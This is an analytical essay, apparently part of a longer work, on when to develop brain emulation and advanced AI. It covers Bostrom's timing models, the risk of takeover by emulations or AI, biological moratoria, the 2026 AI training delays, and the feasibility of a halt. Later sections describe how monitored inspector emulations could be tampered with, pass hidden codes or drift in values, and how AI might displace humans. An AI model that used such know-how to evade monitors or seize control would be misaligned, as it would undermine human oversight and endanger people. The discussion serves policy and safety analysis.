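In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom asked how much it matters when humanity develops advanced technology, compared with whether it survives to do so. The answer depends on whose lives count. On an impersonal view, possible future lives count too, even those whose existence depends on our choice. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose count. Two people who agree on every fact about emulation could therefore still disagree about whether to delay it.

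### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom began with an estimate that seems to favor haste. Our galaxy belongs to a cluster of galaxies with about ten trillion stars. If people eventually settled it and each star supported ten billion of them, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If the stars powered computers that ran human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

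He drew the opposite conclusion because galaxies last for billions of years. If settlers would have one billion years to enjoy, arriving a year late loses a billionth of the total, while going extinct first loses all of it. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a hundredth of the total, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. The number of lives per second doesn't matter, since it multiplies both sides equally. By the same arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one part in a billion.

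On a person-affecting view, the billions of people not yet born do not count, and extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people who already exist, by about 40 years each on average. Bostrom put this harm in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

Speed matters on this view if some people alive today could live until technology stops ageing. They would then have far more than 40 years to gain, and could miss those years either by dying in a catastrophe or by dying of old age during a delay meant to prevent one. Someone who holds this view has to balance the two dangers, whereas on the impersonal view safety nearly always comes first.

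### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom analyzed this tradeoff in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, his 2026 paper on AI. The paper leaves out uploading and the interests of digital minds, but its reasoning can be adapted to any technology that might either save people or kill them.

Bostrom thinks risky surgery is a better comparison for building superintelligent AI than Russian roulette, which several writers have used. A healthy person who refuses to play Russian roulette can expect to go on living, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses an operation may have only months left. The patient might reasonably accept a high chance of dying in surgery in return for a chance of many more years. Everyone alive is in something like the patient's position, because ageing will eventually kill anyone who doesn't die of something else first.

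In the simplest version of the model, humanity launches the technology now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If it succeeds, the average person has 1,400, and if it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching at a risk of x raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means that x < 97 per cent.

The threshold is so high because, in the model, living another 1,400 years counts as 35 times as good as living another 40. If success gave people only 60 more years, the highest risk worth taking would fall to 33 per cent.

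### How long to wait

A patient can also put off an operation until surgeons get better at it. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 the lower rate after a successful launch. Let P be the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose that safety research reduces P at a rate of k a year.

Someone who waits gets a year of ordinary life for each year of waiting. They also gain an extra chance, kP, of surviving the launch, and surviving is worth 1/m₁ years. Against this, they have a chance m₀ of dying before the launch. That loses them 1/m₁ years, but only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − P. The best time to launch is when the gains and losses are equal:

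1 + kP/m₁ = m₀(1 − P)/m₁

Solving for P gives

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀).

Waiting adds to life expectancy only while the risk is above this level, because below it people lose more by dying during the delay than they gain in safety.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and k is 10 per cent. At first, each year of waiting gains people 71 expected years of life and loses them only 17.5. The threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 per cent, and the risk takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. Bostrom derives an equivalent formula, but his table gives 9.4 years, slightly less because he treats 10 per cent as the total fall over a year, which is slightly faster than a continuous rate of 10 per cent.

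Slow progress on safety is a reason to launch sooner. If k, the rate of progress, is only 1 per cent, the risk below which it is best to launch at once rises to about 69 per cent. Launching at once is then best even with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, because another 20 years would barely reduce the risk and many people would die in the meantime. Very fast progress also leads to short waits, because the risk soon becomes small.

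If one person in 40 died each year, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die annually, more than three times as many as actually do. Using the actual rate of about 0.8 per cent lowers the threshold to 6.5 per cent and lengthens the wait to about 20 years. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait is somewhere between 9.5 and 20 years. Under Bostrom's own starting assumptions, this correction is larger than most of the refinements he considers.

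### Discounting, better lives and caution

The basic model values a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life now. Bostrom then adds other assumptions one at a time. These are his results for a starting risk of 50 per cent:

| Assumption | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | None |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
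| As above, and life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | None |
| As above, and each extra year adds less value than the last | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting future years makes it best to wait longer, because most of the years gained from success are centuries away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 present years, and one of 40 years is worth 18. The highest risk worth taking in the now-or-never choice then falls from 97 to 44 per cent. If life after success is also much better, discounting can have the opposite effect, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin sooner.

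The last row allows for risk aversion. Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, even though the bet leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom accounts for this with estimates from health economics of how quickly extra years lose their value. Including them lengthens the wait, but not enough to change the overall conclusion.

Bostrom also thinks that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a disaster and less time to wait for a safer launch. One could object that people have had their full share of life after about 70 years, so the young should come first. Giving them priority would lengthen the wait considerably. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because they now usually bring illness and loneliness, which the technology might prevent. He adds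 that old people value their lives highly even in present conditions. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

### Waiting at the right moment

A delay may do more good once researchers have the actual AI system to study, because Bostrom expects them to learn most about its safety then. In one version of the model, capable AI is five years away and risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. When the system arrives, risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. If the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best pause after the system arrives is 1.3 years. If the decision-maker can also speed up the earlier research, the best plan is to finish that stage as fast as possible and still pause once the system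 arrives.

The launch date can also depend on test results. Bostrom models tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. In the five-year example, if people start without knowing how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 20 to 17 per cent. In other examples, testing shortens the pause because good results let people launch sooner.

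An emulation project could pause in the same way between getting one emulation to work and making thousands of copies. This seems a good time to learn, since researchers could study the mind itself and return it to a saved state after each test. But the test subject might be a person, and some of the most informative tests would involve the kinds of deception and confinement that Bradley and Saad object to. Rivals might also prevent the pause, because this is when a developer would have the most to gain by starting to copy.

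All these models assume that risk falls during a delay. Eckersley and Sandberg think a later start could make emulation more dangerous, because cheaper chips would allow more copies at once. If that effect outweighed the progress in safety, k would be negative: people would die during the delay and the risk of disaster would rise. Both views of whose lives count would then favour going sooner, unless the risk was so high that it would be better never to start.

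### If emulation saves only some people

Bostrom assumes that success would benefit everyone, but emulation might help far fewer people. The next table, which is an illustration and not Bostrom's, uses his life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years but applies the longer one only to a share of the population. If a tenth of people benefit, for example, the average life expectancy after success is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years. The last column assumes an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls at 10 per cent a year.

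| Share who benefit | Average years left after success | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | The same, with 3% discounting | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,400 | 97% | 44% | 9.5 years |
| A tenth | 176 | 77% | 7% | 12 years |
| A hundredth | 54 | 25% | 0.8% | 23 years |
| A thousandth | 41 | 3% | 0.08% | 43 years |

The tolerable risk still looks enormous, at 77 or even 25 per cent, because a few people who live for 1,400 years raise the average. Modest discounting brings it closer to the risks that societies debate in practice.

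Even these figures are too high if something else might save people, because they would then lose less from a delay and much more in a disaster. In the earlier illustration of 560,000 deaths a year, emulation saves 0.9 per cent of the dying, which gives a threshold of about 23 per cent under the formula. But the illustration also allowed a 70 per cent chance that medicine would save people first. If medicine's success would give everyone 1,400 years, people already have an average of 992 years to look forward to. Emulation adds only about 12 more, so it is worth a risk of about 1.2 per cent at most.

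Bostrom makes a similar point about AI. If people became confident that a treatment would arrive within five years and slow age-related decline by 90 per cent, they could wait 50 years for safer AI at a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years. Brain preservation would have the same effect if it worked and people used it.

The average also doesn't show that people's interests conflict. If a tenth of people can benefit and everyone knows who they are, the other nine-tenths gain nothing from a successful launch but would each lose 40 years in a disaster, so for them no risk is worth taking. The 77 per cent threshold would apply to each person only if places were allotted by lottery, or if nobody could tell in advance who would get one.

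This could reverse what priority for the worse off implies. If an emulation costs tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run, the rich will probably be emulated first, while the poor share the danger. Giving extra weight to the poor would then favour waiting until emulation was cheap and safe, though dying people who could afford it would still have reason to want it sooner. Bostrom's argument works better for a medicine that quickly reaches everyone.

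### What people would accept

Bostrom's paper surprised many readers because he had helped make future generations central to the debate about existential risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects that the analysis leaves out future people, and that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion by saying he was only exploring one point of view. Haggstrom thinks researchers are also responsible for which points of view they explore first.

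In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views influence a decision. He had planned a similar analysis from an impersonal view but set it aside because the paper was already long, and he said it might never get done. He conceded that people might quote his results carelessly. The paper makes no policy recommendation.

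Weighting each view by its plausibility is different from multiplying its probability by the stakes it implies. The second method would make the impersonal view prevail almost automatically, because it implies much larger stakes.

In the missing impersonal analysis, individual deaths hardly matter, and the main danger of waiting is that some other catastrophe might end civilisation first. Bostrom cites an earlier model, by Binder in 2021, that weighs this danger against the risk from launching. If another catastrophe has a yearly chance of h, the best time to launch is when the risk from launching, P, equals h/(h + k). With an illustrative h of 0.1 per cent, and the same starting risk and rate of progress as before, people should wait about 39 years, until the risk from launching is down to 1 per cent.

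There are also positions between the two views: someone can give most weight to people alive today and still favour a much longer wait than Bostrom's formula recommends. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations, then in the basic model they could wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 7 per cent.

Haggstrom also doubts that Bostrom's calculations match what people want for themselves. He thinks that if you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent.

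Refusing even a 1 per cent risk is hard to defend on purely selfish grounds. It implies that living another 1,400 healthy years is at most about 1 per cent better than living another 40. Most people who refuse probably doubt that the long life would arrive, or care about more than their own survival. They may want their children to grow up, or the world to continue after they die. Others may see little value in the extra years, like the philosophers in the 2020 survey who would not choose immortality.

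Bostrom replies to the point about children that people also love their parents. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they might want an earlier one for her sake, so the two preferences roughly cancel out. This is reasonable for people now alive, but it does not cover a wish for humanity to have a future, which Bostrom says belongs in the impersonal analysis.

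The strength of this wish is unclear. When Schubert and colleagues surveyed people about existential risk, those asked the plainest version of the question did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Governments usually spend far more on present voters than on distant generations, but they also plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, which suggests that at least some people care about those generations.

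### Whether the person-affecting view is sound

The best-known philosophical objection to person-affecting views is Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose that a developer could hurry and create an emulation whose life is barely worth living, or wait and create a different one whose life is wonderful. The hurried emulation has no grounds for complaint, because it would never have existed if the developer had waited. On a simple person-affecting view, the developer may therefore do either, which many people find hard to believe.

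According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, philosophers long regarded this as the most serious objection to such views, but a growing number now accept the conclusion, and others have built wider versions of the view that avoid it. The paper uses the same problem to construct a new dilemma for both groups.

The problem matters more for some emulations than for others. A mind averaged from thousands of brains, like Emma's, would be a new individual, but a faithful copy of one person might be that same person. If so, even a simple person-affecting view would count the harm of waking up damaged, because it would happen to someone who already exists. Bostrom's model leaves out this harm because the worst outcome it considers is death. If a failed launch could leave people in lasting misery or servitude, possibly in many copies, the highest acceptable risk would be lower.

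### Who gets to decide

A developer who launches a dangerous technology puts everyone at risk, and people can't refuse that risk the way a heart patient can refuse an operation. Haggstrom argued in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, that imposing such a risk requires informed consent. He accepts that asking every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. He criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

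Bostrom answered a related objection, that the analysis puts a social planner in the patient's place. He said that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but analysing the options still helps. With AI, the consequences don't depend on who ought to decide. He also expects the outcome to depend on processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question is how people might nudge them.

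This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Haggstrom. A surgeon who correctly calculates that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still may not perform it against the patient's will. A volunteer for emulation can accept the dangers of being scanned, but cannot accept, on everyone else's behalf, the danger that the volunteer's copies will seize power from them.

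Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. Someone who dies in the year before emulation arrives might have voted for speed, but a young and healthy majority could outvote the dying and lose little in the short term. Still, many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. They would give more weight to a death from a reckless launch than to a death during a delay, and adding up years of life leaves out that difference.

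The 97 per cent threshold leaves out a lot. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of people who die. Killing just under 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live 1,400 years would therefore raise average life expectancy. Almost everyone would call that monstrous, though on an impersonal view it is better than a 97 per cent chance of extinction, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom has replied that the threshold is only the risk below which life expectancy rises, not the risk we should accept. He adds that there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and letting a technology develop, even if the numbers are the same.

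### Whether a takeover would destroy the future

The impersonal argument for delay assumes that a disaster would destroy nearly all the value of the future. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would do so, but some utilitarians point out that AI could kill every human being and then build a civilisation across the galaxy. If its members were conscious and had good lives, a utilitarian who counts all minds equally would not regard the future as lost. The deaths of everyone alive would still be terrible, but that is a person-affecting concern, and it must be weighed against the deaths during a delay.

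A utilitarian would need a further premise to restore the case for delay, such as that the AIs might not be conscious, might suffer, or might fill the galaxy with things of little value. The utilitarians who raise this objection think that people rarely argue for these premises, and suspect that many supporters of delay simply want the human species to survive. Supporters can reply that human lives are the only ones we know can be worth living in the way we care about, and that minds with different values probably wouldn't create what we value. They can also admit that they want humanity to continue and see nothing wrong with that. The objectors answer that if we know so little about AI minds, those minds could as easily be better than ours as worse.

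Supporters of delay are right that ignorance is a reason to avoid an irreversible change. But the gap between displacing biological humans and losing everything of value is wider for emulation, because emulated minds would begin with human memories and values. If one of Shulman's superorganisms displaced biological humans, its members might still find their lives worth living, as Hanson expects emulations to.

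A race to emulation would be an astronomical loss only if something more went wrong after the takeover. Competition could gradually remove happiness and even consciousness, as Bostrom earlier worried, or struggling groups could adopt risky alterations, as Shulman expects. Both are possible, but they require a longer chain of events than a takeover alone.

People who hold these two views may therefore want different safeguards. On a person-affecting view, the priority is to keep existing people alive and protect their property, so that emulations cannot displace them. On an impersonal view, it is more important to control how emulations compete and how they change their own minds. If developers spent a delay only on computer security, they might satisfy the first concern but do almost nothing about the second.

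## Whether a slowdown would hold

A delay gives people time to build either kind of safeguard only if all the leading developers keep to it. Suppose a careful developer is a year ahead and stops for nine months to test its emulations. If its rival carries on, the lead shrinks to three months. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading developer takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. If the careful developer stops for more than a year, the rival finishes first and the testing may have been for nothing.

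### Where governments could intervene

Governments could slow progress in chips, scanning or neuroscience, but this would delay emulation only if they slowed the one that was going to be ready last, or slowed another so much that it became the last. If neuroscience is ten years behind scanning, a five-year ban on large scanning projects would not delay emulation.

Chips are physically the easiest of the three to control. *Slowing Moore's Law* reported that 20 companies could make an older type of chip, but only five could make the newest. A leading factory draws tens of megawatts of electricity, so it would be hard to hide. Production is also fragile. In 2010 the voltage at one Toshiba plant dipped for less than a tenth of a second, which cut the world's output of flash memory that quarter by an estimated 7.5 per cent. Floods in Thailand the next year delayed the fall in hard drive prices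 by about two years, and prices never returned to their old trend.

The political obstacles are much larger. Many of the most advanced factories are in Taiwan, where an attempt to shut them by force could start a war with China, and buyers would smuggle chips out of any country that refused to join. Slower chips would also slow economic growth, which would lead to more deaths from poverty. The essay admits this but assumes that someone has already shown the danger is great enough to justify the harm.

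Even a complete halt to chip-making would come too late to prevent the first emulations, because the world probably already has enough chips to run them. But unless someone found a more efficient program, a halt would keep emulations so expensive to run that nobody could flood the economy with copies. It is the only way to slow emulation that also limits the hardware overhang.

Regulation could focus more narrowly on large scanning facilities. Scanning a human brain would require cutting it into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. Completing the scan in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and manufacturers make only a few hundred suitable ones a year, so a regulator could watch for large orders of the lasers, cameras and positioning stages that go into them. The laboratory would be easier to miss, because the tissue processing might fit into 10 to 20 rooms. A scan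 spread over ten years would also be harder to spot, because it would need only 1,600 microscopes. Controls on scanning can do nothing about an existing scan, which its owner can copy without microscopes.

Withholding funding is probably the most effective way to slow emulation at present. The field is small, and public agencies and charities pay for much of the brain mapping it relies on. If they withdrew, progress would slow almost at once, but so would research on brain diseases that uses the same maps. Withholding funding works only while emulation looks unprofitable. After a convincing mouse emulation, private investors, who have begun to fund brain-inspired AI, could replace the lost money many times over.

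The rules by which neurons learn may well be the last ingredient emulation needs, and research on them is the hardest to restrict, because much of it needs only a small laboratory or a computer. In the 1990s the US government tried to control exports of encryption software. People printed the code in books and sent those abroad, and the government dropped most of the controls in 2000, after federal judges ruled that they violated free speech. Professional disapproval might work better than law here. It can make scientists reluctant to publish a result or to train students in a method, and that could delay the work by years, but probably not decades.

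A government could also leave the research alone and require a licence only for the final step of scanning a person and running the result. This would hinder medicine very little. It would also allow a pause once there was a working system to study, which is when Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful. Most countries' laws on killing and assisted suicide would already forbid scanning living volunteers. Those laws would not cover brains preserved after death, and legislators wrote the rules on donated tissue without emulation in mind.

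Licensing would protect volunteers, but it would do much less to prevent a race between states, because everything else needed for emulation would be ready. Any country that granted a licence could have emulations soon afterwards, and the longer the others had held out, the more copies its chips could run.

### Three moratoria in biology

Biologists have several times agreed to hold back from research they thought dangerous, and the results are better than a pessimist might expect.

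The first case began when researchers learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

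The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. No one is known to have broken the moratorium. It ended because the scientists who called for it had always meant to replace it with rules.

The rules held up research more than the pause had. The US National Institutes of Health issued them in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, when the feared harms had not appeared. Some work on tumour viruses had to wait until then. The rules also came under strain once teams were competing for a valuable result. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule before the authorities had certified it, then destroyed the results and started again. A Harvard team had to take its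 work on the human gene to a high-security laboratory in England. The biotechnology company Genentech beat them both in 1978 by building the gene from chemicals, a method the rules barely restricted.

The second case is heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants could inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make a baby until it was safe and there was broad public agreement. They set no end date and could not enforce their position. Laboratory research on embryos continued.

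The agreement held for about three years. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Investigators in China found that he had forged the ethical approval. Several scientists abroad had known about his plans, and some had tried to dissuade him, but none had warned the public. In 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third edited child had been born by then.

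The breach seems to have strengthened the norm. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a formal moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Governments never adopted it as a treaty, but researchers who reviewed national policies in 2020 found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none explicitly allowed them. A Russian biologist who said in 2019 he wanted to follow He's example did not get permission. By the end of 2025 nobody else had announced an edited baby. But pressure on the norm was growing again. In May 2025 three professional societies asked for a ten-year moratorium, and later that year the American start-up Preventive said it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

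Waiting for embryo editing has done patients little harm so far, because most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Dying people have no such substitute for emulation unless medicine or brain preservation provides one.

The third case, mirror bacteria, is the closest to emulation in timing, because scientists acted long before anyone could build them. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and mirror bacteria would be made entirely of molecules with the opposite handedness. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.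 They asked researchers not to create them, and funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed the danger was not real.

Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up the goal. They had no fixed end date in mind for the moratorium. They thought the technology was at least ten years away, so the moratorium has hardly been tested. Scientists also lose little by it, because it exempts mirror versions of single molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. Scientists have since disagreed about which research to restrict. Mirror ribosomes, for example, would let a laboratory make large mirror proteins cheaply but would also be a big step towards a mirror cell.

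Emulation has the same problem with partial results, which AI developers might use. It differs more from gene editing and mirror bacteria in what a violator could gain. He Jiankui went to prison, and his experiment gave China no advantage over other countries. Mirror bacteria would endanger their makers as much as anyone else. A country that broke a moratorium on emulation might gain a workforce it could copy at will. The race to clone insulin is probably a better guide to how people would behave in that case, and it suggests they would look for a way around the rules before openly breaking them.

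### The AI slowdown of 2026

AI companies have recently tried slowing down while the rewards for speed were very high. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January. The delay of at least six weeks is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Anthropic will wait longer if it has not met its safety standards by then, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026). OpenAI disclosed on the same day that it had paused training and testing of its strongest model in September, which weakened its competitive position somewhat.

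In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), favours slowing down but calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

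The effect of Anthropic's delay on AI progress may be much smaller than the cost to the company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It is so small because Anthropic has delayed one training run but not its research, so most of the work that leads to better models continues.

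Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. This has a larger effect, because the wait applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would lose fairly little, since they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates for the same proposals are similar, but both sets come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so any mistakes in that model would affect both.

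A delay by one company could still matter if others copied it. Amodei thinks good practices spread between companies because they compete for staff. He asks people who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. That seems plausible for practices that cost a few per cent of a budget, but less plausible for a delay that could make a company lose its lead. Lifland expects making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

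The two-to-three-day estimate is a reason not to stop only the most visible step toward emulation. If governments delayed the first human scan by a year while laboratories kept improving their neuron models, developers would be better prepared when the ban ended and might make up much of the lost time.

### How long an AI halt would have to last

Some supporters of emulation hope for a much longer halt to AI, which would have to outlast the work of building emulations. A short calculation suggests that speeding up that work would still not be very valuable.

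Suppose the halt collapses at a constant rate of h per month. The chance that it survives for T months is e^(−hT), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not the enmity of the race model. Now suppose that extra funding lets researchers finish emulation in T months, when they would otherwise have needed D months more. The funding makes a difference only if the halt survives the first T months and then collapses during the next D. The chance of that is at most

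hD × e^(−hT).

The funding helps little if h is very low, because the halt would probably have survived the extra months anyway, or if h is very high, because the halt will probably collapse before anyone finishes. It helps most when h = 1/T, where the halt lasts on average as long as the research takes. Substituting 1/T for h gives a maximum of D/(eT).

With very capable AI to help, emulation might take 12 months, and $100 million spent beforehand might save 0.3 of a month. The maximum is then 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9 per cent. It falls away on either side:

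| Rate of collapse per month | Chance the halt lasts 12 months | Chance that finishing 0.3 months sooner matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 0.3% |
| 8.3% (1/12) | 37% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Nobody knows how fragile a halt would be, and it would be a coincidence if it had exactly the degree of fragility that makes the funding most useful. So the 0.3 per cent used earlier to value the same $100 million is more reasonable than 0.9 per cent.

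If human researchers did the work without such help, it might take 25 years. A halt with an expected length of 25 years would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long, and finishing the work a year sooner would matter in at most 1.5 per cent of cases. None of the biological moratoria has yet lasted half that long.

The constant rate is the weakest assumption. A halt might become harder to maintain each year as chips got cheaper and more people learned how to build AI. But governments might keep it in place longer if they could see that emulation was nearly ready. Faster research would then also make the halt more stable, a benefit the formula leaves out.

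### Open or secret research

Whether developers hold back also depends on how well they can see each other's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms find it harder to hold back when they can hide their progress. A secret emulation project would cause this problem even if its staff were very careful, because rivals who suspected it existed would have to guess its pace.

Eckersley and Sandberg favour open research and open-source software if developers can keep the computers that run emulations secure. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, they think openness may be more dangerous. This is presumably because a thief could download the published software and run emulations on other people's computers, rather than only on machines the thief owned or rented.

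The AI company Anthropic has strong reasons to protect its models, yet it recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Yicai. That number is worrying for a company so aware of the danger, but the fixes also show that defenders can now fix such problems in bulk.

Open research also makes it cheaper for new competitors to join the race, and it would give AI developers any partial emulations that turned out to be useful. Emulation developers could reduce these problems by publishing only their progress, schedules and safety test results, which rivals need to know in order to hold back, and keeping individual people's scans private, as most volunteers would surely insist. The learning rules are a harder case because outside scientists would need them to check whether an emulation is faithful, but they are also what an AI company would most like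 to have.

### Inspectors who can be copied

Once emulations existed, they might help enforce limits on themselves. Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other, each run by copies from its own superorganism. Both want to ban some dangerous technology, but neither will let the other's inspectors move around freely, because they might spy.

The solution is a joint team of inspectors, with copies from both sides. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and every member can check the team's sensor data. Each member also has its own way to alert the world to a violation. All other messages from the team must be public and too short to contain hidden codes. The states regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved version, which erases any military secrets they have learned. There could be enough inspectors to watch every citizen.

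This is an ingenious answer to the spying problem, which has hindered arms control agreements between human governments. But it can't enforce a slowdown before emulation, because it relies on emulations. It also depends on the secure computers that Eckersley and Sandberg hope for, since a state that could secretly alter its rival's inspectors would control what they reported. If Hanson is right that copies' values drift apart in ways that are hard to detect, frequent resetting would help, but an inspector with no memory of last month might miss a violation that builds up slowly. Shulman also warns that the same methods could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, which makes an inspector for every citizen a frightening prospect even when the purpose is good.

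Without such an arrangement, competition may decide what happens. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, compares this with the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Farming took over even though few people would have chosen that outcome. Assadi thinks three things could prevent something similar: a world government, strong cooperation between states, or weapons that favour defence so heavily that a society can safely ignore its rivals. If each had an even chance of appearing when the others had failed, there would be a 12.5 per cent chance of getting none. Shulman's inspectors would provide strong cooperation between states, and he expects that a large enough network of them would amount to a world government.

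Assadi also notes that countries can keep up costly restrictions for a long time. Many regulate nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the rules probably make those countries less competitive. A ban on emulation might also last while emulations were slow and expensive, because a country that kept to it would lose very little. But if emulations allowed an economy to double every few weeks, countries that banned them would be in much the same position as the hunter-gatherers.
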